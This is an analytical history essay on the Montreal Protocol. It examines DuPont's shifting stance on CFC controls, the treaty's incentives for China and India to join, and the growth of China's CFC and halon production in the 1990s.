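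Article 5 countries received 90 percent of the world's reported CFC imports that year but supplied 43 percent of the exports. They accounted for 83 percent of consumption but 66 percent of production. Consumption had therefore shifted further toward these countries than production had, and companies in industrialized countries were still selling to customers whom producers in China and India could also supply.

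## Did the established producers back controls to hold off cheaper rivals?

Producers in industrialized countries lost most of their share of CFC output by closing their own plants, and DuPont had publicly supported a complete phase-out since March 1988. One explanation is that DuPont and other large producers supported global limits because they expected less competition and higher profits. CFCs were a low-margin commodity that newcomers could learn to make. A worldwide ban would replace them with compounds that were harder to make, partly protected by patents and several times as expensive.

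The hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the producers expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, and the second is that they wanted to keep out cheaper rivals. Testing the second claim requires identifying those rivals. In 1986 DuPont's main foreign competitors were European and Japanese, while China, India and South Korea together made only 1.4 percent of the world's CFCs.

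### From opposition to phase-out

After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont called it unproven and argued against regulation. It also promised, in Congress and in newspaper advertisements, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. *Du Pont*, a hostile chronology of the company's statements, dates one advertisement to 30 June 1975 and cites a trade magazine that, two weeks later, quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

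The 1978 US ban on most CFC sprays eliminated a third of DuPont's CFC business, according to Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy. When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, to resist them. DuPont argued that any further controls should be international.

| Date | American industry | European producers |
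|---|---|---|
| 1980 | DuPont helps to found the Alliance and leads opposition to new US rules | Continue to sell CFCs for spray cans |
| September 1986 | The Alliance accepts international controls; DuPont then supports a worldwide limit on emissions | Suspect that DuPont has made a breakthrough in substitutes |
| January 1987 | – | Accept a limit on production only if it leaves room for growth |
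| September 1987 | DuPont supports the Protocol's 50 percent cut | Atochem opposes the treaty until the end of the talks, then accepts it |
| Early March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses to stop production | – |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont adopts a complete phase-out as its goal | ICI plays down the news, since CFCs were clearly on their way out |
| December 1988 | – | Hoechst supports an eventual phase-out |

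DuPont's change of position in 1986 was cautious. In DuPont's statement that September, Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. He added that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. He concluded that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition to substitutes, while EPA wanted ten.

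The European companies had more to lose from even a modest limit. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that the European Community had relied on data and arguments from ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, whose executives sometimes sat on official delegations. During the talks, the Americans came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was describing his opponents, as he was the chief American negotiator, but the letterhead is an unusually concrete detail.

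### The case for a commercial motive

Maxwell and Briscoe make the fullest argument that DuPont acted for profit. The American spray ban left producers with too many plants, which held prices down for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. Smith puts the after-tax operating income of DuPont's CFC business at 1.6 percent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 percent in the early 1980s. At 3 percent, annual sales of $600 million would have earned $18 million.

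Producers of substitutes were likely to face less competition than producers of CFCs. Each substitute would need its own process and a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could enter the market. The large producers also planned to specialize in different compounds, which would limit competition further. Maxwell and Briscoe report projected prices of five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12. At five times the price, DuPont could have sold a fifth as much and still matched its old revenue, though its costs would also have been higher. The market for substitutes could exist only if governments restricted cheap CFCs.

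In its 1986 statement, DuPont publicly acknowledged that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to commercialize substitutes. It said it could introduce them in about five years with the right incentives.

Maxwell and Briscoe's argument is an instance of a more general theory. *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) argues from a range of cases that environmental rules work best when they benefit the companies they regulate. If the costs are also spread thinly over everyone else, companies lobby for the rules and the rules tend to last. CFCs fit this description well, because they made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. The theory explains why such a rule is stable, but it cannot show that a particular company changed its mind because it expected to benefit.

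Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, models how a polluting company could gain from regulation. Two identical firms first decide whether to pay for a clean production method. The government then sets a tax, τ, on each unit of polluting output, and the firms lobby over its level. Finally they produce and sell. In the simplest version, total demand is fixed at 1 and each firm's costs rise with its output. If only one firm has invested, solving Grey's equations gives:

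clean firm's output = ½ + τ

polluting firm's output = ½ − τ

With a tax of 0.2, the clean firm has 70 percent of the market. Before paying for the investment and the lobbying, it earns almost twice what it would with half the market, while the polluter's profit falls by nearly two-thirds. The clean firm therefore wants a high tax. In some cases it would invest only if it could lobby for one.

Grey uses DuPont as the leading example, but wrongly says it opposed regulation until March 1988. It had supported a worldwide limit eighteen months earlier. He also quotes Glas on the "tremendous market potential" that would follow once most of a $3 billion market was "regulated out of existence". Dialogue Earth attributes a similar remark, about a "billion-pound market", to the division's head in 1988. These comments show that DuPont saw an opportunity once controls were coming, but they are weaker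 evidence of why it had accepted them.

### Science, American law and reputation

Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success. He describes American industry as pragmatic and says it recognized the growing scientific consensus. In his account, the treaty set off the race for substitutes by assuring companies that the CFC market would shrink.

DuPont's own scientists contributed to its change of position. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American spray-can market. In June 1986 Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, who worked on ozone for DuPont, tested the effects of continued growth. Maxwell and Briscoe report that almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss, and that senior managers accepted that production should not rise.

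American law was another source of pressure. EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFCs from refrigeration and other products posed a danger, which obliged it to act. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to do so and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986. Without a treaty, American companies risked facing limits that their foreign competitors did not. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers had already lost 20 percent of the global market because of the spray ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays.

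Reputation mattered most in early 1988, when three senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its old promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* described the letter as an embarrassment, though company officials denied that it had affected their decision to stop making CFCs. A DuPont vice-president argued internally that if the company waited, other producers would announce their withdrawal first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so the company had little reason to damage its reputation to protect them.

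### What the timing shows

By 1980 DuPont's margins were already poor and it had identified several alternatives to CFCs. That year it also patented a way to make HFC-134a. Yet it organized the opposition to controls and, according to Smith, spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s. Low profits and the prospect of substitutes therefore cannot explain its support for controls in 1986 without some new pressure. The legal deadline, the growth in CFC use and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole all came in 1985 and 1986.

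Science alone does not explain DuPont's change of position in 1986 well either. The company's September statement said that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and it did not mention the Antarctic hole. DuPont expected that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades and gave this as a reason to limit CFCs, although it had earlier given scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Fear of American regulation fits the timing better. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and the Alliance's director both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted.

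The scientific explanation is much stronger for 1988. In early March, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, senior managers agreed within a week, and DuPont announced its new goal on 24 March. The market did not change comparably during those three weeks.

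Even so, the findings did not force DuPont to go so far. Falkner points out that the panel did not prescribe a policy and most user industries still defended the Protocol's 50 percent cut. He thinks DuPont saw where the science was heading and wanted to influence how the phase-out was arranged. A DuPont executive later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but it reveals little, because the company had considered the commercial implications two years earlier.

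The evidence from research spending is mixed. DuPont revived its substitutes programme in 1986, before the treaty, but Smith reports that until 1988 the division's research spending, as a share of sales, was less than half the company average. DuPont was evidently not betting heavily on substitutes when it first supported limits, though it may equally have been waiting for governments to guarantee the market. Smith adds that DuPont could have raised CFC prices after the treaty but kept them steady to retain its customers for the new products.

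### Differences between companies

DuPont's position in 1986 and 1987 fits the idea that companies supported controls if they had good prospects in substitutes and resisted them otherwise, but the positions of ICI and Atochem do not. Both European companies resisted strong controls during the negotiations, although Falkner counts them, along with DuPont, among the companies with a head start on substitutes, thanks to their size and to research in the 1970s. ICI opened a commercial HFC-134a plant in the same year as DuPont.

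Spray cans better explain the difference between European and American producers. They were still the largest use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in Europe, and spray-can manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons that the CFC makers did not control. European producers therefore stood to lose sales that no new refrigerant would recover, while American producers had already lost their spray-can sales. This explanation is still commercial, but it considers the existing sales each company could lose as well as the new products it hoped to sell.

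The Alliance's support for controls is harder to explain by the commercial hypothesis. Most of its members used CFCs and would have to pay more for substitutes, yet it accepted international controls before DuPont announced its own change. Users and producers both feared stricter American rules, which gave them a common reason to accept international ones. DuPont had also worked to win the users over, and the extra cost to most of them was small, so their agreement does not rule out a profit motive for DuPont. When DuPont moved to a complete phase-out in 1988, many users did not follow.

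### Which rivals?

The evidence consistently suggests that the competitors DuPont worried about were European. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Grey also describes DuPont as seeking strong international limits that would bind its European rivals. DuPont's 1986 statement refers to "trade and economic equity" between countries, but does not mention producers in developing countries.

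Maxwell and Briscoe call small producers, especially those in developing countries, the "primary losers", because they could not compete in the new markets. They were judging the treaty's effects ten years later, though, and do not claim that DuPont intended those effects. A company would be unlikely to announce such an aim, so DuPont's silence proves little by itself. But these producers' share of output in 1986 was tiny, which makes them an improbable reason for such a large change of strategy.

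DuPont's CFC patents had expired decades before it turned against the chemicals, although a popular variant of the hypothesis holds that it did so because they were expiring. Smith dates their expiry to the 1940s, and even the 1935 patent on CFC-12 had lapsed more than 30 years before DuPont changed its position. Company officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part in the decision.

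### The test of the treaty's terms

The Protocol let producers in Article 5 countries expand for a decade while DuPont cut back. If the polluting firm in Grey's model is exempt from the tax, the two firms split the market equally however high the tax is, and the clean firm earns nothing from its investment. This exemption refutes the claim that the established producers secured a treaty meant to stop low-cost CFC makers from growing, because such a treaty would not have contained it.

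The treaty's terms are only partial evidence of what the producers wanted, because governments gave developing countries extra time to comply in order to persuade them to join. DuPont might have preferred a stricter treaty, but it supported this one, and its subsidiaries in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico could use the same extra time.

A narrower version of the claim is still plausible because the treaty restricted exports. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and limits on consumption covered imports from any country. A Chinese factory could supply growing demand at home, but it could not take over DuPont's customers in Europe or Japan as DuPont withdrew. Producers could therefore sell expensive substitutes in the richest markets without being undercut by imported CFCs. Overall, the evidence weakens the exclusion hypothesis without refuting it, although an American company that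 wanted such protection in 1987 would have been worried mainly about European rivals such as ICI and Atochem.

The best evidence that established producers excluded developing-country companies concerns CFC substitutes. When governments revised the treaty in 1990, developing countries wanted guaranteed access to the new technology, but the revision did not require patent holders to license it. Seidel and colleagues report that Indian companies later looked for a licence to make HFCs and found three options: a very high fee, a minority stake in a joint venture, or limits on their exports. They accepted none, though an Indian company eventually made HFC-134a.

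## The terms that brought developing-country producers into the treaty

By June 1990 the Montreal Protocol's 60 members accounted for over 90 percent of the world's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), but China and India had not joined. A treaty among the existing producers could have cut output quickly, but new plants in non-member countries could then have made up much of the reduction. To persuade developing countries to join, the treaty gave them extra time to comply and a continued supply of CFCs, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 it also offered to pay their compliance costs.

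### Why the existing producers were not enough

CFC output could grow outside the treaty in two ways. Companies could build plants to serve local customers as incomes rose, or producers facing limits at home could move production to a non-member country and export from there, which economists call leakage.

*Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries* (Kohler, Haaga and Camm, 1987) estimated how far local demand might grow by 2000. It worked out how car and refrigerator ownership, imports of air-conditioning machinery and the use of CFC sprays rose with income per person, then applied those relationships to forecasts of each country's population and economic growth. The results depended heavily on the assumed growth rates.

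*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) repeats earlier studies' more dramatic projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 base of CFC production even if all four obeyed the Protocol. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. The four countries had about 2.3 billion people in 1990, so the ceiling would have allowed them about 700,000 ODP tonnes a year, or two-thirds of the 1986 world total.

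Growth in China and India could have cancelled out the cuts in the original treaty. The treaty's ceiling for developing countries would have allowed the two to use about 600,000 ODP tonnes a year together. They used about 49,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, according to figures in OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). An increase of about 550,000 tonnes would have slightly exceeded the 508,000 tonnes of CFC production that industrialized countries had agreed to cut by 1998. If the two countries had stayed outside the treaty, the ceiling would not have applied to them.

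Actual growth was much slower. By 1994 China's use had risen from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes and India's from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes, while the European Union had cut its use by about 300,000 tonnes. But negotiators in 1987 could not have known this, and both countries were investing in production. Pfluger counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989.

### More time and a continued supply

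The 1987 treaty already contained the ten-year grace period. According to the OECD, it was meant to soften the cost of moving to more expensive substitutes. Negotiators thought it would do little extra harm to the ozone layer because the countries that qualified used so few CFCs. That reasoning was sound for most small countries but weaker for China, where use was rising quickly. A plant that opened there in 1990 could lawfully make CFCs for almost twenty years. Seidel and colleagues attribute part of the later shift in production to the grace period, which let CFC use grow in developing countries while it fell elsewhere.

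The long delay also had disadvantages for the countries it was meant to help. It split the world market into countries that used the old chemicals and those that used the new ones. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators and similar goods were prolonging their dependence on CFCs, which would make the eventual change more expensive.

The delay would have been of little use to a country without CFC plants if every foreign supplier had closed, because the country would have had to build its own plant or give up CFCs early. The treaty therefore let industrialized countries exceed their production limits to meet developing countries' "basic domestic needs". The OECD describes the aim as assuring supplies without encouraging new plants. Under the 1990 revision, the extra amount allowed rose from 10 to 15 percent of a country's 1986 output once its ordinary limit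 reached zero. For the industrialized countries as a group, 15 percent was about 150,000 ODP tonnes a year.

China built plants despite the allowance. Zhao and Ortolano report that imports fell from 40 percent of Chinese CFC consumption in 1991 to 5 percent in 1997. Most developing countries kept importing, so the allowance may have discouraged new plants elsewhere, although many of those countries had markets too small to justify a plant anyway.

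Developing-country producers also wanted to supply this market. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, reports a threat to ban India's CFC exports to other developing countries. Such a ban would have favoured Western plants, which could have kept selling to those countries under the allowance.

### Restrictions on trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members. According to the OECD, this was meant to persuade countries to join and to stop production from moving to those that did not. The rules covered the chemicals themselves and, potentially, a large range of manufactured goods.

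| Trade with non-members | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Ban | In force from January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Ban | In force from January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them | Ban on listed products | List took effect in May 1992; members had a year to apply it |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Possible ban, if practicable | Members rejected it in 1993 |
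| Exports of technology for making or using them | Members agreed to discourage these | No outright ban |

The original export ban applied only to developing-country members. Industrialized members could still sell to non-members, but from 1993 they had to count those sales as part of their own consumption, which gave them a reason to urge their customers to join. The 1990 amendment extended the ban to all members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions if it proved that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

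The product list covered refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, fire extinguishers, insulation panels and certain chemicals for making foam. A ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them would have covered many more goods, because electronics factories used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. An expert panel concluded in 1993 that inspectors often could not detect such use and that testing would cost more than it was worth. Exporters could not have known this in 1990, and the possible loss of electronics sales helped persuade South Korea to join in 1992.

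### How China and India held out

China took an early interest in the negotiations. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion in 1984, and the government sent observers to a UN working group in Rome in May 1986. After negotiators agreed on the Protocol's text, the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate an assessment of the costs and benefits of joining.

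Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed officials in the late 1990s, found that the ministries had disagreed about joining. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would displace Chinese products and force CFC makers to close, when most had only just started. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and worried about economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because it supervised the refrigerator makers, which risked losing export markets under Article 4.

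The ministries agreed that China would join only after the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help, a condition that met both sides' concerns. Pfluger reports that a Chinese official proposed an international fund at a conference in London in 1989. Chinese delegates then proposed one at the members' first meeting, in Helsinki that year. India lobbied with them, and both governments argued that the countries that had caused most of the damage should pay for most of the remedy.

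India had more reservations than China. According to Pfluger, about two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used ozone-depleting substances were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all. Officials also feared becoming dependent on foreign companies for substitutes that might themselves be banned within a few decades. The environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and Indian scientists preferred to work on local pollution. India therefore had no groups comparable to the refrigerator exporters and environment officials who wanted China to join.

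Members met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty. Companies with an interest in the result sent observers, including DuPont, SRF from India and Ulsan Chemical from South Korea. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that on the first day India warned it would not sign unless members met its conditions, and that Malaysia accused the United States of "environmental colonialism".

Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million to a fund, or $15 million if other major consumers still outside the treaty joined it. Another major potential contributor, which UNEP's report does not name, accepted the fund only on the understanding that it would not set a precedent for other negotiations.

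Access to technology was the last serious obstacle. Developing countries wanted it on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the industrialized countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". The amended treaty partly made up for this by stating that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend signing it. China's delegate made a similar promise.

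The agreement created an interim Multilateral Fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the entry of China and India. The fund could pay for converting factories, closing them early, building plants for substitutes or importing the substitutes. The first seven developing-country seats on its Executive Committee went to Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela, since China and India were not yet members.

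China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991. Hansard (1991) records that the members raised the fund to $200 million that month, which suggests that they had set aside about $40 million each for China and India. Pfluger says that India signed in June 1990, a day after China, but UNEP records only that the delegates promised to recommend signing. Hansard's *Montreal protocol* lists the countries that had ratified the amendment by February 1992. India was not among them but joined that June.

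### Why a country might join

An example with invented numbers shows how trade restrictions and payments could work together. Suppose that complying would cost a developing country 10 units, through closed plants and more expensive substitutes. Its own cuts would bring it only 2 units of benefit, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Joining would leave it 8 units worse off, so it would stay out.

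Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders. The damage depends on how much of the world market lies inside the treaty. If that share is m and staying out costs the country 12m, it will join when:

12m > 8

The country will therefore join only if members account for more than two-thirds of the market. If a fund then pays 6 of the 10 units, joining costs the country only 2. The condition becomes 12m > 2, so the country will join once members account for more than a sixth of the market.

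| | Result of joining | Result of staying out, half the market inside | Result of staying out, three-quarters inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade restrictions only | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Trade restrictions and payments | −2 | −6 | −9 |

With half the market inside the treaty, the country is better off joining only if it faces trade restrictions and also receives the payment of 6. With the payment alone, joining would still leave it 2 units worse off. With three-quarters of the market inside, trade restrictions are enough to make it join, but it ends up 8 units worse off than if there had been no treaty. Payments would then make the result fairer without changing the decision. A fund that paid all 10 units would make joining worthwhile even without trade restrictions, and China and India requested something close to this.

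### Trade restrictions or money?

The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, mainly credits trade restrictions with bringing countries into the treaty. Each country would otherwise do best by letting the others make the cuts, but the restrictions make it prefer to join as long as enough others have, so growing membership puts more pressure on those still outside.

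A threat to restrict trade works only if outsiders believe it, since a country that restricts trade also harms its own companies. Barrett argues that leakage made the threat credible, because if members had kept trading, production elsewhere would have replaced their cuts. He adds that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so the rarity of trade bans does not show that they were unimportant. Members also implicitly threatened to restrict trade with Russia when it seemed likely to miss its limits.

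Barrett argues that payments alone do little to increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain. Their main effect in the Montreal Protocol was to change the task from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. Payments also helped make it fair to penalize poor countries for staying out. Barrett was more cautious about climate agreements. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

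Pfluger disagrees about China and India and calls payments the dominant factor. Zhao and Ortolano use almost the same words for China. The timing supports them, because China and India stayed out until members had agreed to create the fund, even though the 1987 treaty already contained the trade restrictions and the ban on CFC imports took effect in January 1990. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting.

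The attendance list from the London meeting weakens the argument that the fund explains why developing countries in general joined the treaty. More than twenty were already members, including Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, which all had CFC plants. They had joined before the fund existed, though some may have expected one. The OECD concludes that nobody can completely separate the effects of the fund and the trade restrictions. It thinks the fund was essential for bringing in China and India, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for almost everyone else.

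For China, trade also mattered before the fund did. The ministries that assessed the treaty were preoccupied with its trade provisions in Article 4, which gave them a reason to negotiate rather than ignore the treaty. Whether and when China joined then depended on money. India's later experience is harder to explain by money alone. Sharma reports that India expected about $2 billion from the fund but had received only a little over $10 million by mid-1995. India still stayed in the treaty, although leaving would also have ended its chance of receiving the rest.

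### A limit based on future output

Industrialized countries had to cut from their 1986 levels. That year had already ended when the treaty was signed, so no company could increase its output to earn a higher limit. Developing countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption from July 1999 at their average for 1995 to 1997, or at 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. They knew about this rule years before 1995.

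If one country made 10,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997 and another made 13,000, those amounts would become their annual limits from July 1999. The treaty then cut each limit to half in 2005, to 15 percent of the original in 2007 and to zero in 2010. By making 9,000 tonnes more during the three base years, the second country could make almost 21,000 tonnes more over the whole schedule, though the extra output was worth making only if someone would buy it. The ceiling per person would not have stopped China from raising its output to get a higher limit, because its use in 1994 was only about 0.08 kilograms per person.

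If producers had inflated their output to raise their limits, production should have been unusually high in the base years and then fallen. CFC production in Article 5 countries did fall, but in 1998 it was only about 7 percent below the 1995–97 average. China's halon output fell much more, by about 45 percent by 1999. But China had begun a programme to cut halons in 1998 with money from the fund, which is enough to explain at least part of the drop.

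China's production of ozone-depleting substances in 1996 was also 94 percent above the target in its own national plan. Zhao and Ortolano blame inexperienced officials, weak rules and the exclusion of local environmental agencies, at a time when the industries that used these chemicals were growing rapidly. They do not suggest that anyone was trying to raise the future limit, though they say industrial ministries had a reason to overstate consumption, since higher figures could bring more money from the fund. Overstating consumption did not require factories to produce more.

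Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999) provides some evidence that countries did not widely inflate their output. Two months after the freeze began, many developing countries had still not cut production and consumption to the 1995–97 average. Countries that had deliberately raised their output in those years should have found the limit easy to meet.

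## China: the growth of a fragmented industry

Chinese factories made at most 15,100 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1986, a figure that also includes production in India and South Korea. By 1995–97 they were making about 47,000 tonnes a year, and China had also become the main source of halons. The growth came from several dozen producers, most of them small by Western standards. They supplied thousands of manufacturers of refrigerators, foam, fire extinguishers and cigarettes, and the government had little control over the producers or their customers until 1997.

 

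Small foam makers alone numbered more than 1,000.

### Several dozen producers

The earliest count is Pfluger's, of twelve CFC factories in 1989. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *China*, a news summary from the phase-out period, gives 37 enterprises whose CFC production the government planned to dismantle. The World Bank (2014) says that the last six CFC plants closed in July 2007, which implies that 31 of them had closed earlier. The World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) also gives 31, but counts CFC and halon factories together. The 37 may therefore include some halon makers. If so, the number of CFC producers grew less than the threefold rise from 12 to 37 suggests.

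If all 37 made CFCs, their average output in 1999 was about 1,200 tonnes. The American plant whose hourly output EPA recorded could make about 60,000 tonnes a year, more than the whole Chinese industry made in 1999. By the engineers' rule that cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, a plant a fiftieth of that size costs nearly five times as much to build per tonne of capacity. The handicap varied with the size of each Chinese plant.

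Small producers could survive this disadvantage while demand outran supply. The World Bank lists rapid growth, growing profitability and factories scattered across the country among the industry's main features. China's ozone programme covered makers and users in almost every province, some state-owned and some not, and they answered to different ministries. Townships and village committees owned many of the smallest firms that used CFCs.

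### Growing demand and falling imports

The World Bank reports that China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by over 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997. In 1997 the country made about 95,800 tons and used 87,600. These figures are probably in ODP tonnes, because average production of CFCs and halons alone was about 88,000 ODP tonnes in 1995–97.

The growth rate is uncertain because estimates of use in 1986 differ. Growth of 12 percent a year to 87,600 tons in 1997 implies use of about 25,000 tons in 1986. The OECD's figure for 1986 is 46,600 tons, which would reduce the growth rate to about 6 percent. The lower 1986 estimate fits the production data better. If China imported two-fifths of its CFCs in 1986, as it did in 1991, it used at most about 25,000 tons of them. Halons would add to that, so the growth rate may have been somewhat below 12 percent.

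CFC-11, CFC-12 and halon 1211 made up most of China's production and use. Refrigerators needed CFCs as the refrigerant and to form their insulating foam. Refrigerators, foam and fire protection were among the fastest-growing industries in the early 1990s, when the economy was growing by about 12 percent a year, according to Zhao and Ortolano. Cigarette factories used CFC-11 to puff up cut tobacco, and UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* lists 73 production lines to dismantle in 58 factories. Medical inhalers used much less. In 1996 China made sixteen million of them with 400 tonnes of CFCs, less than 1 percent of its CFC output.

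Most users had little reason to switch from CFCs. In developing countries, CFCs for foam were widely available and generally much cheaper than the replacements, according to UNEP's *April 1998 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. The World Bank adds that some alternatives raised safety concerns and others were hard to buy.

Chinese factories could not meet this demand at first, and imports rose in 1992 and 1993. As domestic output grew, imports fell to 5 percent of use in 1997.

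Replacing imports gave producers another source of growth. Suppose a country uses 100 units of CFCs and imports 40 of them, so its own factories sell 60 at home. If use doubles and the import share falls to 5 percent, those factories sell 190 units at home, more than triple what they sold before. This helps explain why so many companies could enter the business at once.

### Halon 1211

Halon 1211 is a liquefied gas used mainly in portable fire extinguishers. The digits in its name give the number of carbon, fluorine, chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule. The single bromine atom accounts for much of its effect on ozone. Its ODP is 3, compared with 1 for CFC-11.

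China's halon output averaged 41,000 ODP tonnes a year in 1995–97. That is about 13,700 tonnes by weight if all of it was halon 1211, and less if some was halon 1301, which has a higher ODP of 10. Chinese halon makers therefore produced less than a third as much material as the CFC makers, but it could do almost as much damage to the ozone layer.

Industrialized countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994, and that year China made almost 90 percent of the world's supply, according to NOAA (1998), the US atmospheric agency. As with CFCs, China's share was high partly because plants elsewhere had closed. The Protocol allowed China to keep expanding production until 2002, when it would freeze production at the 1995–97 average.

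China imported 10 percent of the halons it used in 1991, but by 1997 it was a net exporter. Its exports of CFCs and halons went mainly to South-East Asia and increased after the industrialized countries had stopped production. Those countries had also stopped importing halons for ordinary uses, so Chinese producers had to look for customers in the developing world.

The World Bank's totals give a rough estimate of these exports. In 1997 China produced about 8,200 ODP tonnes more ozone-depleting substances than it consumed, a difference that equals its net exports under the Protocol's definitions. If these net exports were all halons, they amounted to a fifth of average halon output. The share would be nearer a quarter if China was still a net importer of CFCs, but in either case most of the halon stayed in China.

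Air samples suggest that the growth was large enough to affect the atmosphere. edie's *Increasing halon emissions set back ozone recovery* reports that CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, measured halon 1211 in clean air stored at Cape Grim in Tasmania. The samples showed that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 1988, the year official calculations had assumed they peaked. Paul Fraser, who led the work, thought legal manufacture in China could be the cause.

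The measurements cannot confirm that explanation, because extinguishers made years earlier also release halons. NOAA names both old stockpiles and production in developing countries as main sources of halons. Its scientists warned that if halons kept accumulating, the combined amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would stop falling by 2005, despite the cuts in CFCs.

Much of this halon was avoidable. UNEP's panel found few critical uses for portable halon 1211 extinguishers outside aviation, the armed forces and the police. It estimated that owners could take up to 80 percent of the halon in portable extinguishers out of service.

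### Missing the 1996 targets

The national plan that China submitted to the Multilateral Fund in 1993 set voluntary targets for its production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1996. The treaty's first limit on China's CFCs did not take effect until 1999. Production in 1996 exceeded its target by 94 percent, and consumption exceeded its target by 65 percent.

Production exceeded its target by 94 percent and consumption exceeded its target by 65 percent, so production was about 18 percent higher relative to consumption than planned. Users' demand alone does not explain the larger overshoot in production. Chinese factories had replaced imports and found export customers faster than planners expected.

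The reported consumption figures may also be too high. The industrial ministries collected the data until 1997 and had a financial reason to overstate consumption. Some ministries knew little about what their industries made or used, and their reports were often late. If the ministries did overstate consumption, the true overshoot was below 65 percent and the gap between production and consumption was even wider.

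The government had issued about 30 policies and regulations by 1997, mostly as circulars, which rank lowest among Chinese legal instruments. Zhao and Ortolano described the wording as vague and found that the rules generally contained no penalties or means of enforcement. Most of the rules were meant to stop new companies from making or using the chemicals and exempted existing companies, so a factory that was already operating could increase its output.

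Even the restrictions on new factories were weak. China already required environmental assessments of new industrial projects, which it could have used to stop new CFC plants. In 1995 the only instruction the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) gave local environmental bureaus about these assessments was to simplify them for projects that cut ozone-depleting substances. The office managing the Fund's projects had no authority over assessments and wanted to avoid delays.

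Local environmental bureaus normally enforced the rules of the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA), but NEPA left them out of the ozone programme until 1997. NEPA said this simplified management, but some local officials believed it wanted to control the Multilateral Fund's money. As a result, nobody routinely checked companies' figures or visited factories after a conversion. Some bureaus first heard of a project when officials invited them to approve the finished work. One refused, and the factory opened six months late. Shanghai was an exception because its agencies had joined the programme voluntarily in 1993.

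### Producers, users and weak administration

The refrigerator industry had about as many companies as the CFC and halon industry. Zhao and Ortolano's *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* (1999) compares refrigerator makers with foam makers. The refrigerator makers did better at cutting ozone-depleting substances, even though the technical change was relatively simple for foam.

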